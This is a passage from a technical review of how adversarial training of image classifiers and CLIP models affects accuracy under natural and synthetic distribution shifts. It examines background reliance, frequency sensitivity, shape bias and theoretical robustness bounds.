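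Comparing ΔCLIP with a standard model of the same size gives a better estimate of the loss of accuracy. *CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023), from the same laboratory, reports 81.1% zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for a standard H/14 model trained on DataComp-1B, and ΔCLIP is 6.3 points lower. The two models' training schedules and captions differ, so they aren't a matched pair. But the gap is about the same as the loss for the ConvNeXt-L adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, even though ΔCLIP was trained on a thousand times as much data.

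The comparison with OpenCLIP also gives little evidence that adversarial training itself raised ρ on new photographs. On ImageNetV2, ΔCLIP is 3.9 points above the line, while OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, is 4.8 points above. Web-scale data is enough to explain both results. ΔCLIP's advantage is larger on sketches and would fit the pattern seen in smaller networks, but without scores from an equivalent model with standard training, there is no way to tell how much of that advantage came from the adversarial perturbations.

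Average accuracy can hide a large loss on a single dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of different kinds of land, both standard L/14 models reach about 62% zero-shot accuracy, while ΔCLIP reaches 37.8% and the adapted models reach between 18% and 26%. ΔCLIP is larger and learned from more data than the standard models, so its lower accuracy is probably not due to its size or a lack of data. Land seen from above has few distinct outlines and much fine texture, and a network that has learned to ignore small variations in pixel values may no longer pick up the texture that distinguishes a pasture from a field of crops.

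## Experiments on backgrounds, textures and image frequencies

Accuracy on a shifted test set doesn't show which parts of an image a network relied on, so several research groups have changed one aspect of the image at a time, such as the background, surface texture or fine detail, and compared how standard and adversarially trained networks respond. Most of these altered images are synthetic shifts. They can suggest why adversarial training helps on paintings and not on household photographs, but they don't measure natural robustness.

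### Pasted backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and pasted objects cut from its photographs onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in the MIXED-SAME version, and from a random image in MIXED-RAND, where it carries no information about the label. The background gap is accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus accuracy on MIXED-RAND. Both versions contain pasted objects, so cutting and pasting alone should not produce a gap. Networks with ordinary ImageNet training have gaps between 6.0 and 13.6 points.

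*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports this test on twenty of the adversarially trained networks that Salman and colleagues released. There is one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five l2 budgets (ε = 0.25 to 5 on the 0-to-1 scale) and five l∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). Nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l∞ networks have a larger background gap than the standard networks. The gap is 18.9% of MIXED-SAME accuracy for the ResNet-50 trained at l2 with ε = 5, and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

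Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the 18.9% loss is almost 20 points less accurate on clean images than the standard one, and a less accurate network can lose a larger share of its accuracy without relying more on the background. For example, using invented scores, if the standard network gets 86% on MIXED-SAME, a relative loss of 9.7% leaves 77.7%, a drop of 0.57 on the logit scale. The same logit drop would take an adversarially trained network from 70% to 57%, a relative loss of almost 19%. Lower accuracy could therefore explain the whole difference. The comparison doesn't include a standard network with equally low clean accuracy, which would be the right control.

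The difference between l2 and l∞ training is stronger evidence. Moayeri and colleagues chose budgets that give each l2 network roughly the same clean accuracy as an l∞ network, and at the largest budgets the l∞ networks are slightly less accurate. If low accuracy were the only cause, the l∞ networks would have enlarged gaps as often as the l2 networks. The choice of norm therefore seems to affect reliance on backgrounds, although ten networks per norm, from only two architectures, is a small sample.

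The result is similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the kind of bird. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on these images, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten l2 networks and six of the ten l∞ networks have a larger accuracy gap than the standard network, and the gap grows almost steadily with the budget.

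A larger gap on Waterbirds may be partly due to weaker bird features. The new final layer can use any feature that predicts the label, and the background predicts it 95% of the time. If adversarial training has removed some of the fine detail that distinguishes a gull from a crow, the layer will rely more on the background, even if the network represents backgrounds no better than before.

Results on other architectures are mostly similar. A double-width ResNet-50 adversarially trained under l2 with ε = 5 has a background gap on ImageNet-9 that is 50% larger than the standard network's, but some l∞ versions have smaller gaps than the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of these l∞ networks may have less room to fall because it is already low, but they say their theory doesn't explain why l∞ training would reduce reliance on backgrounds.

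Another of their experiments suggests why a network under attack might benefit from a spurious feature. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener, then gave ResNet-18s standard training. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was a more reliable clue, as long as the test images kept the same pattern. This gain was up to four times the gain on clean images. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 of the 255 steps. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 8/255 can undo only an eighth of that, so the tint remains useful when finer clues fail. Large natural background features, such as a green lawn behind a dog, may be similarly hard to erase.

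### Noise on objects and backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured the loss of accuracy. A network that relies on the object should lose more when the noise covers the object. They used two datasets that mark the relevant regions of real photographs:

- RIVAL10 covers 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten coarse ones, and outlines each object. It requires a new final layer for the ten-class task.
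- Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 classes and marks the regions with core features, so the original classifier needs no retraining.

With l2 training, sensitivity to the object or core region, relative to the rest of the image, falls on both datasets as the perturbation budget grows. With l∞ training, it falls on RIVAL10 but not consistently on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this exception to how easily an attacker can change a background clue. RIVAL10 has ten very different classes, so the attacker must change a background a lot before it suggests another class, while a small change may be enough among the 1,000 classes of Salient ImageNet-1M. By a theorem in the same paper, l∞ training favours spurious features only when they are harder to change than core ones. Moayeri and colleagues only conjecture that this applies to the two datasets, which also differ in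 their labels and in whether the final layer needs retraining.

The noise tests are hard to interpret because adversarial training changes how networks respond to noise. The scores correct for each network's general noise robustness, but if adversarial training protects the kinds of detail found on objects more than those found in backgrounds, the measured sensitivity to objects would fall even if the network relied on objects as much as before. The noise tests and the pasted backgrounds agree for l2 training, so it is fairly likely that l2 training makes networks rely more on backgrounds. The results for l∞ training are mixed.

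### The ObjectNet claim

Moayeri and colleagues also argue that adversarial training harms robustness on ObjectNet, a natural-shift test set whose photographs have unusual backgrounds. To allow for lower clean accuracy, they divide ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy. This ratio is lower for adversarially trained networks, while the corresponding ratio for the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C is roughly constant. They infer that adversarial training does harm only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

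Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't remove its influence, because the ratio also falls as clean accuracy falls along the baseline trend. In the earlier invented example with the more severe shift, the ratio is 0.39 for a standard network with 76% clean accuracy and 0.29 for one with 62%, although both lie exactly on the trend.

Real networks with standard training also have a lower ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy when their ImageNet accuracy is lower. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the ratio is 0.32 for ConvNeXt-L, 0.24 for ResNet-50 and about 0.19 for VGG-19. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as VGG-19 and a ratio of 0.18. We would therefore expect a lower ratio from any less accurate network, whether or not it relies more on backgrounds.

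The constant ratio on ImageNet-C needs a different explanation. In the collection that Taori and colleagues tested, the ratio of average accuracy under artificial corruptions to clean accuracy is 0.55 for a standard ResNet-50, but only 0.38 for AlexNet and 0.39 for a small ShuffleNet. The ResNet-50 adversarially trained at l∞ with ε = 4/255 has a ratio of 0.52, although its clean accuracy is close to the ShuffleNet's. So adversarially trained networks handle these corruptions better than expected from their clean accuracy. The contrast that Moayeri and colleagues found is probably that adversarial training helps on corruptions but not on ObjectNet, rather than that it does harm only on ObjectNet.

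The evidence does not support the claim as stated. Adversarial training does lower ObjectNet accuracy, so τ is negative, but the ratio is not good evidence that ρ is negative too. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is consistent with a penalty of about two points, but differences in architecture could also produce a gap of that size. Even a clearly negative ρ would not show that backgrounds are the cause, because ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, which change the appearance of the object itself.

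### Sensitivity to image frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as the transition from sky to ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or grain. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how networks respond to each frequency separately. They altered an image X by adding a single wave pattern:

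$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here U is the wave pattern with frequency coordinates (i, j), scaled to an l2 norm of 1. The number v sets the strength of the perturbation, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Yin and colleagues measured the error rate for every pair (i, j) and plotted the results as a heat map, with low frequencies at the centre and high frequencies towards the edges.

On CIFAR-10, the standard network makes many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network is much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Training on images with Gaussian noise has a similar effect. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and on several corruptions, averaged over five severities.

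| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 83.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 82.9 |

Yin and colleagues explain the gains on noise in terms of image frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing most of the picture. Attacks on a standard network contain relatively more high-frequency energy than natural images do, and training on them teaches the network to ignore high frequencies. Random noise also has much of its energy at high frequencies, so the network becomes more resistant to noise too. Many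 kinds of blur remove fine detail that such a network hardly uses.

The same change should make networks more sensitive to fog and reduced contrast. These corruptions mostly alter low frequencies, which carry the broad patterns a network must rely on when it no longer uses fine detail.

The CIFAR-10 results support this second half of the explanation less clearly than Yin and colleagues suggest, because the adversarially trained network also loses nine points of clean accuracy. For a network with 87.3% clean accuracy, a line through the standard network's scores with a slope of 1 on the logit scale would predict about 70% on fog and 55% on contrast. The adversarially trained network scores higher on both. The network trained with Gaussian noise gives clearer evidence of harm, since it keeps 93.7% clean accuracy but falls to 57.0% on contrast.

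Adversarial training also greatly reduces the accuracy of ImageNet models on images with altered contrast. In Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at l2 with ε = 3 scores 32.1% on these images, while the standard ResNet-50 scores 83.6%. Lower clean accuracy can't account for a difference this large. A standard ResNet-18 is 6 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on clean images and 7 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one, but it still scores 71.9% on images with altered contrast.

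Average scores can hide this trade-off, and two papers could reach opposite conclusions about the same network's robustness to corruptions by averaging differently. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises average accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points but worsens the mean corruption error, a common summary score, by 8%. That score divides each error rate by the standard network's before averaging, so a rise in the error rate on brightened images from 5% to 13% counts heavily.

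Frequency content is also an incomplete explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency profile as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. But its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because those carry so much of the image.

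The effect of adversarial training on noisy images also differs between datasets. Gavrikov and colleagues found that it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet pictures with uniform noise from 38.0% to about 26%, whether the training uses l2 or l∞ perturbations. They propose that adversarial training hurts when the frequency profile of the test images differs greatly from that of the training images. But adversarial training helps on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, whose profile also differs greatly from that of the training images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies networks are sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so results from small CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to photographs of ordinary size.

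The trade-off does seem to appear under one kind of natural shift, the small changes between neighbouring video frames. Among the non-standard models of Taori and colleagues, ρ under artificial fog or altered contrast correlates at between −0.50 and −0.64 with ρ on these frames. Models that handle fog unusually well tend to be less stable from frame to frame, while models that withstand attacks tend to be more stable. On ObjectNet, the corresponding correlations are weak, between 0.07 and 0.31. Frequency sensitivity may help explain the video results, but it does little to explain how models handle ObjectNet's unfamiliar rooms and viewpoints.

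Models can also become more robust without this trade-off. AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, reached 86.1% average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions and raised clean accuracy to 96.9%. It scored 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast edits. Among the 15 corruptions, accuracy fell only on pixelated images, by about 2.5 points.

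### Preference for shape over texture

Texture consists largely of fine detail, so a network that ignores high frequencies might rely more on shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the usual test for this preference. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the texture of another, to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional networks (CNNs) tended to answer "elephant", while people answered "cat". Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

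$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

People have a shape bias of about 0.96 and a standard ResNet-50 about 0.21, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. Geirhos and colleagues raised their networks' shape bias by training on repainted images, and reported that this also made the networks more robust to many distortions. If adversarial training also raises shape bias, that could explain its gains on drawings.

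Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-18s on repainted images from Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are smaller. They also trained an underfitted standard network with clean accuracy similar to that of some adversarially trained ones, a control that the background tests lacked. In the table, "repainted" is the percentage of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly after repainting.

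| Training | Caltech-256: clean | Repainted | Tiny ImageNet: clean | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 72.0 | 7.3 |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 60.4 | 7.2 |
| l∞, ε = 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 69.4 | 18.3 |
| l∞, ε = 4/255 | 72.2 | 21.1 | 61.9 | 20.5 |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 54.4 | 18.8 |
| One-step attack, ε = 4/255 | 73.9 | 22.0 | 63.4 | 20.2 |

After repainting, the adversarially trained networks keep about twice as many correct answers as the underfitted network on Caltech-256 and nearly three times as many on Tiny ImageNet. Lower clean accuracy therefore can't explain why they are less sensitive to texture changes. But they don't always classify more repainted images correctly in total. On Caltech-256, the network trained at 8/255 gets about 13% of all images right both before and after repainting, compared with 14% for the standard network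 and 17% for the network trained at 1/255. On Tiny ImageNet, every adversarially trained network in the table does better than the standard one by this measure.

The benefit doesn't seem to require much resistance to attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained with a one-step attack has 0.13% accuracy under PGD, and the network trained at 1/255 has 0.18%, but both do far better than the standard network on repainted images. Adversarial training might therefore reduce reliance on texture simply by exposing the network to varied, slightly damaged images.

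Zhang and Zhu also pushed pixel values towards black or white, which removes much of the texture but sharpens outlines. Adversarially trained networks kept more of their accuracy, and those with higher accuracy under attack were less affected. Sensitivity maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, were more concentrated on object contours for the adversarially trained networks. These maps depend on the method used to produce them, so the accuracy tests are better evidence.

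### Shape preference and accuracy on sketches

Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained against l2 attacks relied more on shape. Gavrikov and colleagues extended this finding to l∞ attacks, other convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives accuracy in percent for three ResNet-50s and for people. Clean accuracy covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the other tests use 16 broad classes. An answer on the conflicting-cue images counts as correct if it matches the shape.

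| Images | Standard | l2, ε = 3 | l∞, ε = 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.8 | 62.8 | 63.9 | – |
| Conflicting cues | 17.4 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 77.6 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 75.3 |
| Repainted | 34.4 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 47.1 |
| Edges only | 23.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 87.1 |
| Sketches | 61.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 91.6 |

Both kinds of adversarial training more than double the number of shape answers on conflicting-cue images, but accuracy on sketches falls slightly. Accuracy on pictures reduced to edges, which contain almost nothing but shape, rises by only two points and remains more than 60 points below people's. A greater preference for shape therefore doesn't make a network good at recognising line drawings. It may still offset some of the damage from lower clean accuracy, since without that preference a network that lost 13 points on ordinary photographs might have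 lost much more than two on sketches.

XCiT-S12, a transformer in the same comparison, behaves similarly on sketches. Adversarial training at l∞ with ε = 4/255 raises the share of its answers based on shape from 25.6% to 46.8%, but its sketch accuracy stays at about 71%. Its accuracy on repainted images falls from 57.8% to 48.8%, whereas that of the convolutional networks rises. The transformer was already more accurate than people on repainted images, so ignoring texture could help it less.

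*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* looked for a general relation between biases and generalization across 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. Among the adversarially trained networks, average accuracy on renditions, sketches and repainted images rises with shape bias up to about 0.5, where the network uses shape and texture about equally, and then falls. This would fit the earlier finding that moderate l2 budgets give the largest gains on ImageNet-R. Among networks trained in other ways, shape bias is only moderately related to accuracy on these images.

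Other results from the same collection are evidence against shape bias as a general cause of robustness. Networks with more shape bias are less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and only strongly texture-biased networks improve much on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs generalises better than the standard ResNet-50 on most tests, yet both have a shape bias of 0.21.

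Comparisons among the adversarially trained networks in this collection also can't establish that shape bias causes their gains. Their training settings differ only in the type and size of the attack. As the attack budget grows, shape bias changes together with clean accuracy and frequency sensitivity, and any of these could explain the rise and fall. A better experiment would hold the budget fixed and vary shape bias, for example by adding repainted images to the training data.

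Networks can improve on renditions without giving up high frequencies. Across the whole collection, networks with some ability to classify pictures from high frequencies alone tend to do better on every kind of test except attacks. Adversarially trained networks have almost none of this ability. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix gains more on ImageNet-R than any of the plain adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and it correctly classifies some high-frequency pictures that most other networks get wrong. Adversarial training and data augmentation thus seem to improve accuracy on renditions in different ways.

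A network that prefers shape does not necessarily have individual units that detect shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) compared hidden neurons with the network's answers on conflicting-cue images. In adversarially trained networks, the neurons were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased, and mostly detected simple, low-level features. Such a network could favour shape because fine textures have become less useful to it, without having learned anything new about outlines.

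In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the test behind much of this research, because pictures with conflicting cues show which cue has more influence on a network's answer but not how much the network depends on either. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured the effect. Under this test, convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape (the form of small parts of an object), while newer architectures such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers depend on it much less.

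If Burgert and colleagues are right, the rise from 17% to 44% on images with conflicting shape and texture may come more from weaker use of texture than from better use of shape. The higher accuracy on silhouettes suggests some improvement in the use of outlines, but the tiny gain on edges suggests that this improvement is limited. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture than networks for everyday photographs. This supports the texture explanation for the low EuroSAT accuracy of adversarially trained CLIP models.

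## What theory predicts about norm-bounded training under a shift

In simplified settings, some proofs guarantee that adversarial training gives a low loss on every distribution close enough to the training data. Others show that it makes a model depend more on spurious features. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the shift, the attack and what a standard model has already learned.

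### A guarantee for nearby distributions

Suppose that moving every image in the training distribution P by at most ε, without changing its label, produces a new distribution Q. Every image in Q is then a perturbed version x + δ of some image in P, so its loss can't exceed the highest loss in the ball around x. Averaging over all images gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

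Adversarial training minimises an estimate of the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when Q is formed by moving each image to the point in its ball with the highest loss, so the adversarial loss is the highest average loss over all distributions that can be formed by moving each image within its ball.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, connect this to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case over a whole set of distributions. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another:

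$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

Here M is a way of pairing examples from P with examples from Q. The cost c is typically the squared distance between the paired images, or infinite if their labels differ. Ordinary adversarial training limits how far each image can move, while a Wasserstein limit restricts only the average cost. If the average squared l2 distance can be at most 9, an adversary can move each of 100 images by 3, or move only one of them by 30.

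Searching over all such distributions sounds hopeless, but a duality result reduces it to a search around each training example:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{L(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

In this formula, z₀ is the original example, z is its perturbed version and γ sets the penalty for moving z away from z₀. Sinha and colleagues fix γ, find the perturbed example with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty, and update the network on it. If the loss is smooth in the pixel values and γ is large enough, this search has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. PGD has no such guarantee. Sinha and colleagues can then certify that, with high probability, the loss on any distribution within distance r is at most γr, plus the average penalised loss on the training set, plus an error term that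 shrinks as the training set grows.

The certificate is useful only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. More robustness requires a smaller penalty on perturbing the data, and with a small penalty the method becomes a heuristic like PGD. The proof doesn't cover networks with the common ReLU activation, because they aren't smooth enough. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too loose for security-critical uses, and they leave out the error term when they plot the certificate. Their image experiments use adversarially perturbed images of handwritten digits, not naturally shifted photographs.

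Even for shifts inside the ball, a low worst-case loss doesn't mean that adversarial training beats standard training. A shift might move every image by ε in a harmless direction, so that both networks keep their clean accuracy. The ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues would then score 75.8% with standard training and 63.9% with adversarial training (l∞, ε = 4/255), so τ would be −11.9 points even though the guarantee held.

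### The bound of Yi and colleagues

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove a bound for any network that resists perturbations, however its developers trained it. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.) Let κ be the largest change in loss that an l∞ perturbation of size 2r can cause, averaged over the training images. With probability at least 1 − η, the gap between the training loss and the worst expected loss within l∞ distance r is at most

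$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\ln 2+2\ln(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training images, d is the number of pixel values per image, and D is the largest l1 distance between two possible images. Yi and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes κ small under further assumptions, including that some network has close to zero adversarial loss on the training set.

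Unlike earlier bounds of this type, this one doesn't grow with the size of the network, but it is far too loose for photographs. An ordinary ImageNet input has d = 150,528. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, D is also 150,528, because a black image and a white one differ by 1 in every value. With r = 4/255, the exponent is about 1.2 billion. No dataset could be large enough to offset that, so the bound is far above M, which the loss can't exceed. Even if real photographs covered only a hundredth of this diameter, the exponent would be about 12 million. Attacking a held-out test set gives a much more useful estimate of the worst-case loss, although an attack can miss the true maximum.

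The same paper's experiments test synthetic corruptions and text. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions, l∞ adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's average accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. But accuracy on foggy images fell from 67.0% to 41.0%. On ImageNet-C, l2 training raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%, but the standard network is an unusually weak baseline. It keeps only a fifth of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with 55% for the standard ResNet-50 tested by Taori and colleagues. The most severe corruptions also change images by much more than a typical attack budget, so the theorem wouldn't explain these gains even if its bound were tight.

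### How far away is a new photograph?

Even a mild change to the same photograph can exceed the budget. Brightening a photograph by 10 of the 255 steps changes each pixel value by 2.5 times an l∞ budget of 4/255. Over 150,528 pixel values, the l2 size of that change is (10/255) × √150,528, or about 15, which is five times a budget of ε = 3. If a second photograph of the same mug differs from the first by a typical 25 steps per value, which is modest for a new viewpoint, the l2 distance is about 38. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results don't extend to data as distant as ImageNet-R, because most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon.

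Two distributions can still be close when individual photographs from them are far apart. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process, so for many of its pictures the original process could have produced a nearly identical one. But changing the mix of pictures can require large pixel changes. If a tenth of the pictures must change from easy views to hard ones, and each moves a pixel distance of 38, the average squared distance is about 145, compared with 9 if every picture moves by 3. A limit of 3 per picture would rule out the change from easy to hard views.

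In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore consider the Wasserstein framework less practical for the varied shifts in real data. They trained ResNet-18s on several domains and tested them on a domain left out of training. The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in several styles. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and NICO shows objects in different contexts, such as on grass. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows results for their own method, MAT, which applies the same perturbation to every image in a domain.

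| Dataset | Standard | Per-image adversarial training | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| OfficeHome | 62.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| VLCS | 74.4 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| NICO | 73.2 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| Average | 72.9 | 72.7 | 73.9 |

Per-image adversarial training has an average τ of −0.2 points in these tests and +0.1 in a separate comparison with fixed training settings. The small gain on PACS and the loss on NICO fit the earlier contrast between renditions and unfamiliar settings, but the NICO result has a reported uncertainty of almost ±2 points.

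### Perturbations shared across a domain

Wang, Wang and colleagues also increased the perturbation size on NICO. Accuracy fell sharply with per-image perturbations but held up when all images from a domain shared one perturbation. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a formula that helps explain the difference. For a small budget, adversarial training approximately adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

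$$\underbrace{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big\|}_{\text{one perturbation per image}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\big\|}_{\text{one perturbation per domain}}$$

Suppose a domain has two images with loss gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The first number is the sensitivity to the object, which looks different in each image, and the second is the sensitivity to the grass they share. The gradients have an average length of √10, or about 3.2, mostly from the object. Their average is (0, 1), which comes entirely from the grass because the object terms cancel. Per-image training therefore mainly reduces the network's sensitivity to details of the object, while training with a shared perturbation reduces its sensitivity to the background.

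The measured benefits of sharing perturbations are small. Xin and colleagues trained on the ImageNet-9 images whose pasted backgrounds match the class, then tested on random backgrounds. Shared perturbations raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.6%. Wang, Wang and colleagues also analyze a toy dataset of cows on grass and camels in the desert. They prove that with shared perturbations, under certain conditions, a lower bound on the model's reliance on the background no longer rises steadily as the correlation between animal and background strengthens. But a low lower bound doesn't guarantee low reliance, so their experiments are better evidence than the proof.

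### How an attack can favour a spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues prove their main theorem for linear regression. The target is Y = ⟨X, θ\*⟩ + W, where X is a Gaussian vector of features, W is noise, and θ\* has non-zero weights only on core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known. For a model with weights θ, the expected squared error under an lp attack with budget ε is

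$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where σ_θ² is the mean squared error without an attack. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the dual of the attack norm. It is the l2 norm for an l2 attack, the l1 norm (the sum of absolute weights) for an l∞ attack, and the largest absolute weight for an l1 attack.

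The proof is short. Let e = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error before the attack. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which is at most ε‖θ‖_q in size by Hölder's inequality. Some allowed δ reaches this limit in the direction that increases the error, so the size of the error becomes |e| + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2]+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\,\mathbb{E}|e|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

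Because e is Gaussian with variance σ_θ², its average absolute value is √(2/π) σ_θ, and rearranging gives the theorem. Among models with the same ordinary error, adversarial training therefore assigns the lowest loss to the one with the smallest dual norm, even if that model uses spurious features.

An example with two features shows the effect. Suppose the target equals a core feature x₁ with variance 1, and a spurious feature x₂ exactly copies x₁ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then predict equally well on that data. The l2 norm is 1 for (1, 0) and √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71 for (½, ½), so an l2 attack does less damage to the second model. For an l∞ attack, the dual norm is l1, which equals 1 for both models, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce the damage.

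The result changes if x₂ is three times as large as x₁. The weights (0, ⅓) still predict perfectly, but their l1 norm is only ⅓, so l∞ training now relies entirely on the spurious feature. The table compares the resulting weights, ignoring the fact that a large budget also shrinks all weights towards zero. The last column gives the mean squared error on new data in which x₂ keeps its size but is independent of x₁. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

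| Spurious feature in training | Attack | Preferred weights | Dual norm, compared with 1 for (1, 0) | Error after the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = x₁ | l2 | (½, ½) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = x₁ | l∞ | any split adding to 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x₂ = 3x₁ | l2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 1.62 |
| x₂ = 3x₁ | l∞ | (0, ⅓) | 0.33 | 2 |
| x₂ = x₁/3 | l2 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| x₂ = x₁/3 | l∞ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

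For example, the weights (½, ½) give an error of ½x₁ − ½x₂ after the link breaks, with a mean square of ¼ + ¼ = ½. With the weights (0, ⅓) and the larger spurious feature, the prediction is unrelated to the target and has variance 1, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

An l2 attacker has a fixed total amount of perturbation, so if the model uses a second feature, the attacker must divide that amount between the two features. An l∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so a second feature helps the model only if ε is small compared with the feature's normal variation. The colour tint that Moayeri and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 images met this condition.

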